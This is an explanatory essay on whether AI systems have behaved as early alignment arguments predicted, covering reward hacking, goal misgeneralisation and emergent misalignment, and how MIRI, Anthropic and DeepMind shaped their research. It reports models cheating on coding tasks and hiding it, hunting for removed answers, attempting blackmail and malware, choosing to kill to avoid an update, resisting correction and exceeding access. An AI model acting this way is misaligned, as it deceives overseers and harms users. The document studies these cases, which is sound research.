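Developers could test this disagreement fairly directly. Before training a more capable model, they could write down how often and in what ways they expect it to misbehave, based on tests of earlier models, and then compare that forecast with what happens in monitored use. Accurate forecasts across several large jumps in ability would support the engineering-first side, especially if they covered new kinds of behaviour. Repeated surprises like the one in July would be evidence against that side, but they would support the philosophy-first side only if its members had described them beforehand.

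Successes alone would build confidence slowly. Suppose a safety method has worked on ten successive models, and people know nothing else about it. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule in probability theory, puts the chance that it fails on the next one at 1 in 12. Getting that down to 1 in 1,000 would take 998 successes in a row, and there will not be that many generations of models. Engineers who want more confidence need to know why the method works, as Fermi did.

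Experiments on concealment would bear more directly on the one-try argument. One team can train a model to have a hidden aim and ask a second team to find it, then repeat this with stronger models. If the second team keeps succeeding as the models improve, Greenblatt's level X is high or researchers can raise it. If the second team starts to fail while the models are still far too weak to threaten anyone, good results from later models deserve little trust.

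Commenters on Barak's post named other results that would affect their views. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, expects no case in which an AI takes over its company's data centre and people catch it before some AI succeeds for good. If this did happen, particularly more than once, he would think people had several chances to learn how to control AIs that powerful. Another commenter would find the optimists' case more plausible if models scored close to zero on every safety failure within their abilities, or if researchers completely understood the smallest version of GPT-2, but would probably not change their overall view. A third warned that developers would also see a falling failure rate if their models were learning to hide.

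Steinhardt suggested an experiment that avoids part of this problem by measuring how reward hacking changes with model size instead of setting a pass mark. In reward hacking, a system scores well on the training measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Researchers would test how easily models of different sizes fool people who have five seconds, two minutes or thirty minutes to judge an answer. If the results form a smooth curve, developers could estimate, before training a stronger model, how much supervision it will need. If the curve suddenly bends at some size, they would learn that such thresholds exist, but not where to expect the next one.

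## Whether models have behaved as the early arguments predicted

Philosophy-first writers have published predictions about advanced AI since about 2000, and researchers can now compare some of them with the behaviour of real systems. Predictions made before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 are the fairest to check, because later writers could fit their theories to what language models were already doing. These writers predicted how capable machines would behave, whereas Dreyfus and the Dartmouth group had predicted what machines would be able to do. Most of them had machines far more capable than today's in mind, so current models provide only partial evidence.

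### Reward hacking

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom predicted that a machine might achieve its literal goal in a way its makers would hate. A machine told to make people smile, for example, might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. Two years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Steinhardt and four co-authors, made a similar prediction in engineering terms. It suggested that a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision.

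In December 2016, OpenAI reported a real case involving a program it had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove its boat in circles there, even as the boat caught fire and crashed into others. It scored about 20% more than human players on average, without finishing the race.

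Language models find such loopholes too. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test worlds from 2017. Each world gives the agent a visible reward and keeps a hidden score of how well it does what the designers wanted. Leading models with no training on these tasks earned high rewards but did worse on the hidden safety objectives. Some of the behaviour that looked safe may have occurred only because the models misunderstood the task.

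Gui's *Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026) has the newest measurements on real software. Gui took 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, including Linux, and ran each model three times on each task. The models came from Anthropic and several Chinese companies. The projects' programmers had already made the changes the tasks required, but Gui removed these answers from the test machine and cut off its network. Nearly every model looked for them anyway. Models typically began honestly and started searching when they got stuck, first in the project's records and later across the rest of the machine. They rarely searched on easy problems.

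Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke this behaviour, so the results do not measure how often it happens in everyday work. The count also depends on judging why a model looked somewhere. Gui puts searches through installed software in the most serious category, but a programmer can have honest reasons to check what is installed.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Gui believes that models learned the shortcut during training, in environments where developers had accidentally left the answers accessible. If so, developers could greatly reduce the problem by fixing those environments. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* instead treats the problem as an inherent result of optimizing any stand-in for the real aim, since the behavior appeared without training on the task. But a model could have learned the behavior in earlier training on other tasks.

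One comparison suggests that training affects how often models exploit loopholes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that on one benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 did so 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. This comparison covers only one family of models on one test. The survey also warns against combining rates from different tests, or concluding from them that larger models cheat more.

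The early prediction that capable systems would exploit badly chosen measures was right. But this is little evidence for the philosophy-first approach, because engineers predicted it too and found the first clear cases by building systems.

### Goals that generalize wrongly

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed making superintelligent machines safe by training them to recognize happiness in people's faces and voices, and to value it. Yudkowsky objected in a 2008 book chapter that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. The pictures would satisfy the goal the machine had learned, but, as with mesa-optimization, that goal would match the intended one only in training.

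In a 2022 paper, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play CoinRun, a game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the character still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end. The reward was correct, since it came only from reaching the coin, but the program had learned a different goal that earned the same reward in training.

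This confirms the mechanism on a very small scale. In every level the program trained on, running to the end also meant reaching the coin, and the researchers could make the failure rarer by moving the coin in some of those levels. Developers of large models cannot easily list all the differences that might matter, so they may not know which examples to add.

### Consistent preferences

Omohundro also predicted in his 2007 paper that advanced systems would have consistent preferences. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with what it had at the start, but less money. He expected that a system able to modify itself would remove such inconsistencies.

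In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested language models for this. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred and then looked for a set of values that would explain the answers. In their formula, outcome x has an average value μₓ and a spread σₓ, which allows for answers that vary between attempts. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

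P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is worth 1 more than y and both spreads are 0.5, the model should choose x about 92% of the time. A model that answered at random would have a 25% chance of circular preferences among any three outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models fitted the formula better and had fewer circular preferences. The models also had some values that no developer had intended. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that lives in some countries were worth much more than lives in others.

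This is good evidence for Omohundro's prediction about consistency, but it comes from answers to questions and does not show that the models act to bring about the outcomes they choose. A model can also have consistent preferences without having a single narrow goal. It could give consistent answers because it is imitating a fairly consistent person. Amodei accepts that models become more coherent over long tasks as they grow more capable, though he thinks they have many humanlike motivations.

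### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues at Truthful AI, a safety non-profit in Berkeley, found the most discussed evidence about generalization by accident, while studying whether models can describe habits they have learned. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they first trained a model on examples of risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of $100 over a certain $50. The model then described its approach to decisions as "bold", although the training examples never used words like "risk".

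The researchers next trained GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. When asked for ratings out of 100, the resulting model rated the security of its code at 15 and its own alignment at 40. The researchers decided to check whether it really was misaligned.

The retrained GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of open-ended questions unrelated to code, and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. Ordinary GPT-4o almost never did. The retrained model wrote that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazis and suggested that a woman poison her husband. Betley and colleagues called the effect "emergent misalignment". It was weaker in the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when asked for code.

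The team also ran control experiments, which Quanta and The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describe:

- A model that learned from the same requests with secure code showed no misalignment.
- Nor did a model whose training examples had users asking for insecure code for educational purposes, even though the answers were the same.
- A "jailbroken" model, which the team had trained to accept harmful requests, accepted many more of them but gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often.
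- A model that learned to write insecure code only after a certain trigger was misaligned only when the trigger was present.
- Training on 500 different examples had little effect, while training on 6,000 had a strong one.

The experiment with educational requests is the most informative. It used identical code but changed whether the person writing it seemed to be deceiving the user, so insecure code cannot be the whole cause.

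Other teams soon found stronger versions of the effect. Researchers at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports, and got malicious answers up to 40% of the time. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the effect by reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded bad advice (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). A reward is only a number and carries much less information than a written example, so they suspected that training was drawing on something already present in the model.

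#### Competing explanations

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the harmful training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits this activity into separate features, and selected the 1,000 out of 2.1 million features that had increased most. They turned these features up or down and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. Turning up one of them, which they named "toxic persona", made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misalignment in the retrained models. Further training on only about 200 harmless examples also reversed the effect of the insecure code.

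On this account, the harmful examples strengthen bad personas the model already has from pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for the source of persona features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, proposes that, in general, training on an answer makes the model's assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer. Suppose the odds that the assistant is malicious start at 1 to 999, and that a malicious character is twice as likely as an honest one to write flawed code unasked. Ten independent examples would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, raising the probability of malice to just over 50%. If the user asked for flawed code,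 both characters would write it and the odds would stay the same. This explains the experiment with educational requests, but 500 examples did little, so each example evidently shifts the odds less than in this calculation.

Li, Dai and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, 2026) reject the idea that the whole model switches to an evil persona. Before the harmful training, they measured how far the model's internal representation of each test question was from its average representation of the training questions. After training, the model gave more evil answers to the nearer questions. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between a question's distance and the evil in its answers was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. Models simply instructed to play an evil character showed no such pattern.

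Li and colleagues also rewrote advice as code and code as advice, keeping the content the same, and the misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Their main correlations come from the layer of each network that gave the best result, which inflates them, although many other layers showed the same tendency. Their findings are evidence against a complete change of character but are consistent with a partial one that is strongest near the training data.

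A simpler explanation is that the training damaged the model's safeguards. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* takes this view, comparing the safeguards to a superego that the training broke. Wang and colleagues have evidence that missing safeguards cannot explain the whole effect. A version of GPT-4o without safety training scored only 7% on their misalignment test, and its bad answers were confined to a few narrow areas. Harmful training then made this version broadly misaligned too.

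The size of the effect is also uncertain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the measured misalignment of the same answers varied substantially depending on the judge, and, in reviewing the field, describes the cause as still contested.

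#### Whether anyone predicted it

Betley and colleagues expected people to say afterwards that the result was obvious. Before publishing, they gave AI safety researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

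Mowshowitz collected the reactions in *On Emergent Misalignment*. Yudkowsky wrote that he "wouldn't have called this outcome" and that it was possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far. He took it as a sign that training had linked many good things in the model, including secure code and kindness to users, so people might get more useful work from AIs before those AIs became dangerous. One commenter, Colin Fraser, had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably, but he was still surprised. Mowshowitz thought the closest earlier research was a 2024 paper showing that a single internal direction controls whether a model refuses requests, but he did not think that paper implied that a model trained on bad code would praise Hitler.

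People who had long warned that training would generalize in strange ways can fairly count this result as an example. But they did not specify how it would generalize, and almost any odd result would have fitted their warning. The persona account deserves more credit, since from 2022 onwards several writers had described language models as simulating characters. However, they were describing models that already existed, and nobody seems to have published a forecast of this particular result.

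### Understanding human intentions

In a 2007 essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagined a machine that grants wishes without understanding them. Someone asks it to get their mother out of a burning building and as far from the centre as possible, so it blows up the building, killing her and throwing her body clear. A language model given the same request would understand that the mother should survive. This looks like evidence against the early arguments, but people dispute whether the early writers ever claimed that an advanced AI would misunderstand such requests.

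Matthew Barnett argued in a 2023 essay on LessWrong that GPT-4 had made part of the problem easier than MIRI's researchers expected. They had stressed how hard it would be to describe human values to a machine, and GPT-4 could judge most everyday outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a very intelligent machine to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them. Earlier texts support them on this. In 2013 Rob Bensinger of MIRI published *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*, and Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that a machine may understand what its programmers meant and still pursue the goal they gave it.

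But Barnett's point was that developers now have a usable judge of human values while their systems are still weak. He had not accused the early writers of denying that a superintelligence would understand those values. Bostrom had expected this understanding to come too late. He warned that by the time a machine could easily understand people's intentions, it might resist any attempt to change its goals. Language models learned to understand those intentions while developers could still retrain the models. The early writers were right about what they had claimed, but the order of events has been more favourable than Bostrom feared.

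*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* attributes this order to pretraining on human writing, which requires a model to learn human concepts very early.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss emergent misalignment in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, an online resource for their book. They call it a minor piece of good news and doubt that it matters for superintelligence. They think a model's idea of goodness is probably wrong in ways that would matter if a superintelligence pursued it very hard. For instance, Llama 2 refused to explain how to gut a fish because it classed this as unethical. They also argue that a model can have an idea of goodness without being driven by it, and that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably pursue a particular concept.

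Emergent misalignment supports their second point. A model that could describe good behaviour gave malicious answers after a little training. But the effect was also easy to reverse, at least in models that could not resist.

### Human or alien drives

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter warned readers not to expect an AI to resemble a person, because the space of possible minds is enormous. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give six cases that they say fit the theory that AIs have alien drives:

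1. In tests, an early version of Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, scheming and attempts to write self-spreading malware.
2. In a fictional scenario, nine out of ten models from different companies chose to kill a person, or at least acted out that choice, to avoid an update.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on coding tasks. One user reported that it apologized when caught and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot.
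4. Grok made antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler".
5. ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
6. Language models drew some users into delusion, psychosis and suicide.

They find the last case especially revealing because ChatGPT will say that encouraging a psychotic person's delusions is harmful and then do it. They take this as early evidence that an AI can know what is kind without acting kindly.

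Barnett and colleagues find all six cases more human than alien, and add that such behaviour is rare. They also note that Yudkowsky and Soares support enhancing human intelligence. They argue that if superintelligent humans would be acceptable, superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans should be too.

There is good evidence that models' behaviour is human-like. Marks and colleagues describe a Claude model that, while running a vending-machine business, told a customer it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. They also gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a sentence about hiding its secret goal, and it continued with "making paperclips". Nothing in its training would plausibly have rewarded that goal, so this apparently alien motive most likely came from human writing about dangerous AI.

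But Yudkowsky and Soares also mention, on the same page as the six cases, conversations between models that turn into gibberish and a Claude model that kept walling Minecraft players into a small box to "protect" them. These are much harder to explain as ordinary human behaviour. Marks and colleagues also leave open whether the underlying network could have aims of its own, separate from those of the assistant character.

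Human-like motives in an AI offer only limited reassurance, because some people seize power when they can. Barnett and colleagues' comparison of AI with enhanced humans depends on which humans the AI resembles.

### Anecdotes and contrived settings

Each of the six cases is a report that something happened, and most give no frequency or comparison. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, makes a similar complaint about research on scheming and compares that research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

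A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers were thrilled, but many relied on their favourite anecdotes and had no good way to check whether a combination had arisen by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" consisted of repeated demands for an orange. Funding for this research collapsed when Terrace published his results.

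Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in much of the work on scheming. They ask for fewer anecdotes, proper control conditions, clearer theories and less language that treats models as having minds. They also distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do. In one well-known study, researchers told the model to achieve its goal "at all costs", and it then acted against its developers' wishes. The model may have been following instructions more than pursuing its own aims. Some models have resisted correction or oversight in staged tests, and researchers dispute how much the wording of the instructions explains this.

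Summerfield and colleagues think the evidence is too weak for strong claims in either direction, and they want better experiments because they take the risk seriously. The work on emergent misalignment meets their standards better than most of this research, since Betley and colleagues reported rates, ran controls and checked whether experts found the result surprising. Its weakest point is that another language model usually scores the answers. When Li and colleagues compared their judge model's scores with a human's on 200 answers, the correlation was only about 0.6.

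Amodei agrees that such experiments can trap models into behaving badly, but says that ordinary training may contain similar traps that developers recognize only afterwards. His main example comes from production training environments where cheating was possible. Anthropic told Claude not to cheat, but Claude cheated anyway and then behaved destructively in other ways, as though it had concluded that it was a "bad person". When Anthropic instead told it to cheat whenever it could, to help developers understand the environments, the wider bad behaviour went away. The experiment with educational requests for insecure code showed the same pattern.

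That result is a better answer to the complaint about artificial settings than any staged scenario, though it may not generalize. Wang and colleagues also trained a model that learned reward hacking on real coding tasks, and it became more deceptive without becoming broadly misaligned. Amodei adds that tests can also make a model look safer than it is, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognized that it was being tested. Scientific American covered a case outside the laboratory in which an OpenAI agent entered a live system while pursuing its task. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called this clearly unintended but did not attribute malicious goals to the model.

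### Predictions and outcomes

| Prediction | Outcome so far | What people still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will exploit loopholes in their goals (Bostrom 2014; Amodei, Steinhardt and others 2016) | Correct, from a boat-racing game in 2016 to coding models in 2026 | Whether better training environments would largely cure it |
| Training can produce a goal that matches the intended one only in training (Yudkowsky 2008) | Correct in a small game | How often this happens in large models, and how badly |
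| Advanced systems will have consistent preferences (Omohundro 2007) | Larger models give more consistent answers | Whether the answers guide what models do |
| Systems will try to stay switched on and keep their goals (Omohundro 2007; Bostrom 2012) | Mixed results, mostly from staged tests | Whether the instructions explain the behaviour |
| Machines may understand people's intentions only when it is too late to correct them (Bostrom 2014) | Wrong for language models, which understood them early | Whether understanding leads to caring as models become more capable |
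| AI minds may be very unlike human ones (Yudkowsky 2008) | Behaviour is mostly human-like, with some strange exceptions | Whether the human-like character is all there is |
| No specific early prediction of emergent misalignment | Up to 20% misaligned answers in the original experiment, and 40% in later ones | Why it happens, and whether it is good or bad news |

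## How the dispute has shaped research programmes

Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI in 2000, made several of the early predictions. MIRI has changed its programme several times since, usually because its leaders changed their minds about how people can prepare for a machine they have not seen. Other researchers started from existing systems, and the companies that adopted their approach now have far more money and staff than MIRI.

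### From Friendly AI to agent foundations

MIRI began as the Singularity Institute, and it first planned to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Its founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, according to MIRI's 2024 strategy update. After looking into the matter, Yudkowsky decided that he had been completely wrong. Around 2003 the institute turned to what he called the Friendly AI problem, how to make such a machine good for people, though it still hoped to build one. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its official purpose until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By 2010 its supporters were insisting on a provably safe design, and Goertzel publicly parted ways with them over it.

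In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took its present name and made agent foundations its main work. Agent foundations is mathematical research on idealized agents, meant to clarify the concepts needed to align very capable AI. MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* argues that people know little about how superintelligent systems will work, so MIRI looked for questions that would matter for almost any design.

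Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, who wrote the agenda, sorted these questions into three groups: how to design agents that reliably do what they should, how to design agents that tolerate their makers' errors, and how to specify what people value. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers. One is about corrigibility, meaning that an agent lets people correct it or switch it off even though its goal gives it a reason to resist. Another is about how an agent could justifiably trust a more intelligent successor whose individual decisions it could not predict.

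A reader of *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed. He thought safety and capability had to develop together, and said that in his own work even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Brooks had made the same case for building robots.

### What logical induction solved

MIRI's best-known result from this period concerns logical uncertainty, such as that of someone who knows exactly what a program does but hasn't had time to work out its output. Standard probability theory does not allow for this. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, and a claim must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating it.

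*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) answered this by treating probabilities as prices in a market. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Traders look for bad prices. If a share in φ and a share in "not φ" cost 40 cents each, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and be sure of receiving $1, without knowing what φ means. Or suppose shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" always cost 5 cents. About a tenth of them will pay out, so a trader who keeps buying makes an average profit of 5 cents a share.

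A set of prices that changes over time is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy can be computed in polynomial time (roughly, reasonably fast) can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that produces such prices, and proved that many properties of good reasoning follow from this rule. The prices of φ and "not φ" approach a total of $1, and the price of a bet that a distant digit of π has a particular value settles at about 10 cents if nobody has a quick way to predict the digit. The algorithm also learns to recognize many kinds of true statement long before anyone proves them.

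The algorithm can even handle claims about its own prices, which look paradoxical. An example is a share in the claim "today's price for this share is below 50 cents". The claim is true at any price below 50 cents, so traders buy, and false at 50 cents or more, so they sell. If they switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price balances the market. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore allowed only strategies that change smoothly with the price. Traders then buy less and less as the price approaches 50 cents, and the market can settle very close to it.

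They were frank about what remained. They called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and described four open problems:

- **Choosing what to think about.** Nobody can tell the algorithm to concentrate on a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture.
- **Reasoning about impossible cases.** In 1993 mathematicians could sensibly discuss what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. A proof came the next year, and anything at all follows from a contradiction. This matters for AI because an agent that runs a fixed program and compares three actions will in fact take only one, so its program makes the other two logically impossible.
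- **Inventing theories.** Einstein explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers already knew about, and this rightly counted in favour of his theory. A logical inductor finds new patterns only by trying every possible fast method of detecting them.
- **Running on a real computer.** The algorithm is extremely slow, and nobody can calculate in general how long its prices will take to become good.

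"Logical Induction", by Garrabrant and colleagues, made real progress on logical uncertainty, a conceptual problem that philosophers and mathematicians had worked on since at least 1950. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that it would also lead to practical methods, as Solomonoff induction had, but left that for experiments to decide. Developers have since trained large networks to prove major theorems, which counts against any suggestion that capable reasoning first needs a theory like this. But MIRI mostly wanted such theories to help designers understand whether a reasoning system would be reliable, and the success of trained networks doesn't establish whether designers can do without them for that purpose.

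### MIRI's failed research push and its turn to advocacy

MIRI had already begun to hedge by 2016, when it announced in *New paper* that it would devote about half its research time to a new machine learning agenda and the other half to agent foundations. In 2017 it made a larger change and began a set of projects that involved much more engineering. Soares later said the part that most excited him was an attempt to find practical foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent. MIRI kept most of this work private.

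MIRI also grew. It expected to have 20 research staff in early 2020 and planned to add about ten more by the end of 2021. In 2020 it spent a little over $7.4 million and received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy has given MIRI $15.9 million in total, the most of any recent donor listed in MIRI's *Top Contributors*.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. They stopped partly because they thought AGI might arrive before such slow work could produce results.

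This is weak evidence against philosophy-first research, because the abandoned projects were the engineering-heavy ones and outsiders cannot examine work that MIRI never published. In the same update, MIRI singled out two new pieces of theory as the most interesting public work of the year. One of them, infra-Bayesianism, is a way to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses under consideration. MIRI's broader verdict is more damaging, because by early 2024 its leaders believed that the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed.

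MIRI had meanwhile become more hopeful about politics. After the release of ChatGPT, the public and policymakers took the risk of extinction more seriously than it had expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named broad public communication and policy change as the new top priority, aimed at an international agreement to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. This aim follows from Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that people get only one try, since without a strong theory the remaining option is to stop. Both men now think people should first try to make humans more intelligent, then let those humans work on alignment.

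Lisa, a colleague at MIRI, added a dissenting note to the strategy update, arguing that MIRI was best at research and should hire more people for empirical work. A reader thought the leaders were giving up on theory too early, because perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and many of them shared the same assumptions. For comparison, physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they did not need it.

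The figures below, from MIRI's *Independent Auditor's Report for 2023* (2024) and *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025*, show how far MIRI moved.

| Year | Research | Outreach | Research as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3.58 million | $0.19 million | 95% |
| 2023 | $5.10 million | $0.95 million | 84% |
| 2024 | $3.25 million | $1.76 million | 65% |
| 2025 | $1.76 million | $3.80 million | 32% |

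MIRI's research includes studies that support its policy work, such as studies of how to monitor AI chips, so technical alignment probably received even less than the last row shows. Advertising spending rose from $250 in 2024 to about $350,000 in 2025, the year Yudkowsky and Soares published their book.

Donors have supported the change. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the institute raised $3.4 million of its $6 million target, including matching funds, in its first fundraiser in six years. MIRI then received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million, more than it spent in 2025, from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

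### Starting from existing machine learning

In June 2016, a month before MIRI announced its machine-learning agenda, Amodei, Steinhardt, Christiano and three other researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wanted to study accidents, meaning unintended harm from badly designed AI. They knew the arguments about superintelligence but thought that people could discuss accidents productively without them, and that extreme scenarios often led to speculation too vague to be useful. They preferred to start with practical problems in the machine learning of the day.

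They used a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems:

- **Side effects.** The robot may knock over a vase because that is the fastest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking.** It may cover up a mess instead of cleaning it.
- **Oversight.** People cannot check everything it does, so it has to learn from occasional feedback.
- **Safe exploration.** It should experiment with mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
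- **Changed conditions.** Habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Engineers could turn each of these problems into an experiment on a small system, and many did. Later work on gridworlds and CoinRun took the same approach. The problems also apply to more capable machines, so *Concrete Problems* was closer to MIRI's concerns than its tone suggested. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares several research agendas and finds that neither *Concrete Problems* nor MIRI's 2014 agenda directly addressed how an AI should serve several people who want different things.

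Later in 2016, Paul Christiano made a clearer argument for the approach. He wrote that people might build "prosaic" AGI by scaling up known techniques, without any new insight into the nature of intelligence. If so, researchers already had the main ingredients and could start working on how to align such systems. Even showing that nobody could align them would be useful, because it would give people a strong reason not to build them.

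Christiano's case for studying prosaic AGI, meaning AGI built with methods like those already in use, directly answered MIRI's claim that people knew too little about future designs to study them. He needed to show only a reasonable chance that AGI would be prosaic, since without such research nobody would be ready if it was. He has turned out to be right about the direction of the field, because today's most capable systems are large networks trained by methods from the same family.

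Christiano put this belief into practice in 2017, when he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training a system on human preferences. A person watches two short clips of a simulated robot and chooses the better one. The system learns to predict these choices and then uses its predictions as a reward. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, although nobody had written down what a backflip is. Developers later used the same idea to turn language models into helpful assistants. It is probably the most widely used alignment method so far, but it has also raised the concern that models will learn to give answers people approve of rather than answers that help them.

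Prosaic alignment is a view about which machines to study, and it is compatible with theoretical work. In 2021 Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, where he did mostly conceptual and mathematical work on how to make a trained model's answers reflect the information it has learned.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Its *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, calls the company's approach empirical and gives two reasons. One is that people find it very hard to plan safety methods in advance and have to develop them by trial and revision. The other is that the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, so safety researchers need access to the largest models.

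This belief about method is also a justification for running a company. Large models cost far more than a charity can usually raise, so Anthropic builds and sells them. In September 2025 it announced a single investment round of $13 billion, about 1,700 times what MIRI spent that year. Most such funding pays for computing power and products rather than safety research, but it gives Anthropic's safety researchers models that MIRI could never train. However, another strong competitor may make everyone move faster. Anthropic, which stood to gain from going ahead, acknowledged this danger and judged that the benefits outweighed it.

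*Core Views* allows that experiments may fail. It describes an optimistic case in which existing methods are nearly enough, an intermediate case in which alignment takes a great deal of work, and a pessimistic case in which nobody can solve it in time. Anthropic said that in the pessimistic case its job would be to gather evidence of the danger and warn the world. In *Hello World*, the first post on its alignment blog, OpenAI similarly hopes that empirical safety research will help people decide whether the whole field should slow down. Both companies want measurements first, whereas MIRI wants to stop now because it thinks the argument is already strong enough.

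In April 2025 Google DeepMind set out its own plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Rohin Shah led the work, and Alexander Turner, who has criticised his own theorems about power-seeking, was a co-author. The paper assumes that AGI will come from the current kind of machine learning, that its abilities will not stop at the human level, and that nobody knows when it will arrive. It also assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that a modest increase in computing power and research effort will not produce a large jump in ability.

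Much of the plan depends on that assumption, as does OpenAI's practice of releasing models in stages. Shah and colleagues favoured methods that developers could add quickly to existing training, because AI that speeds up AI research could squeeze many steps into a short time. They wanted to train a model to behave well, using AI to help people judge its work, and to monitor it and restrict its access in case the training failed.

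In engineering, "defence in depth" means using several overlapping safeguards, and it works best when they fail for different reasons. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven alignment techniques with seven ways they might fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques would fail in the same conditions. They recommend prioritising methods with different weaknesses, sometimes even over more reliable ones. If they are right, a field that puts nearly all its money into adjusting the same kind of model is taking an extra risk.

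### Scientist AI and formal guarantees

Yoshua Bengio accepts much of the theoretical case that capable agents will tend to seek power, and concludes that people should build a very capable system that is not an agent. In February 2025 he and colleagues proposed such a system, Scientist AI, which would explain observations and answer questions but have no goals to pursue in the world. That June he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it, with about $30 million from donors.

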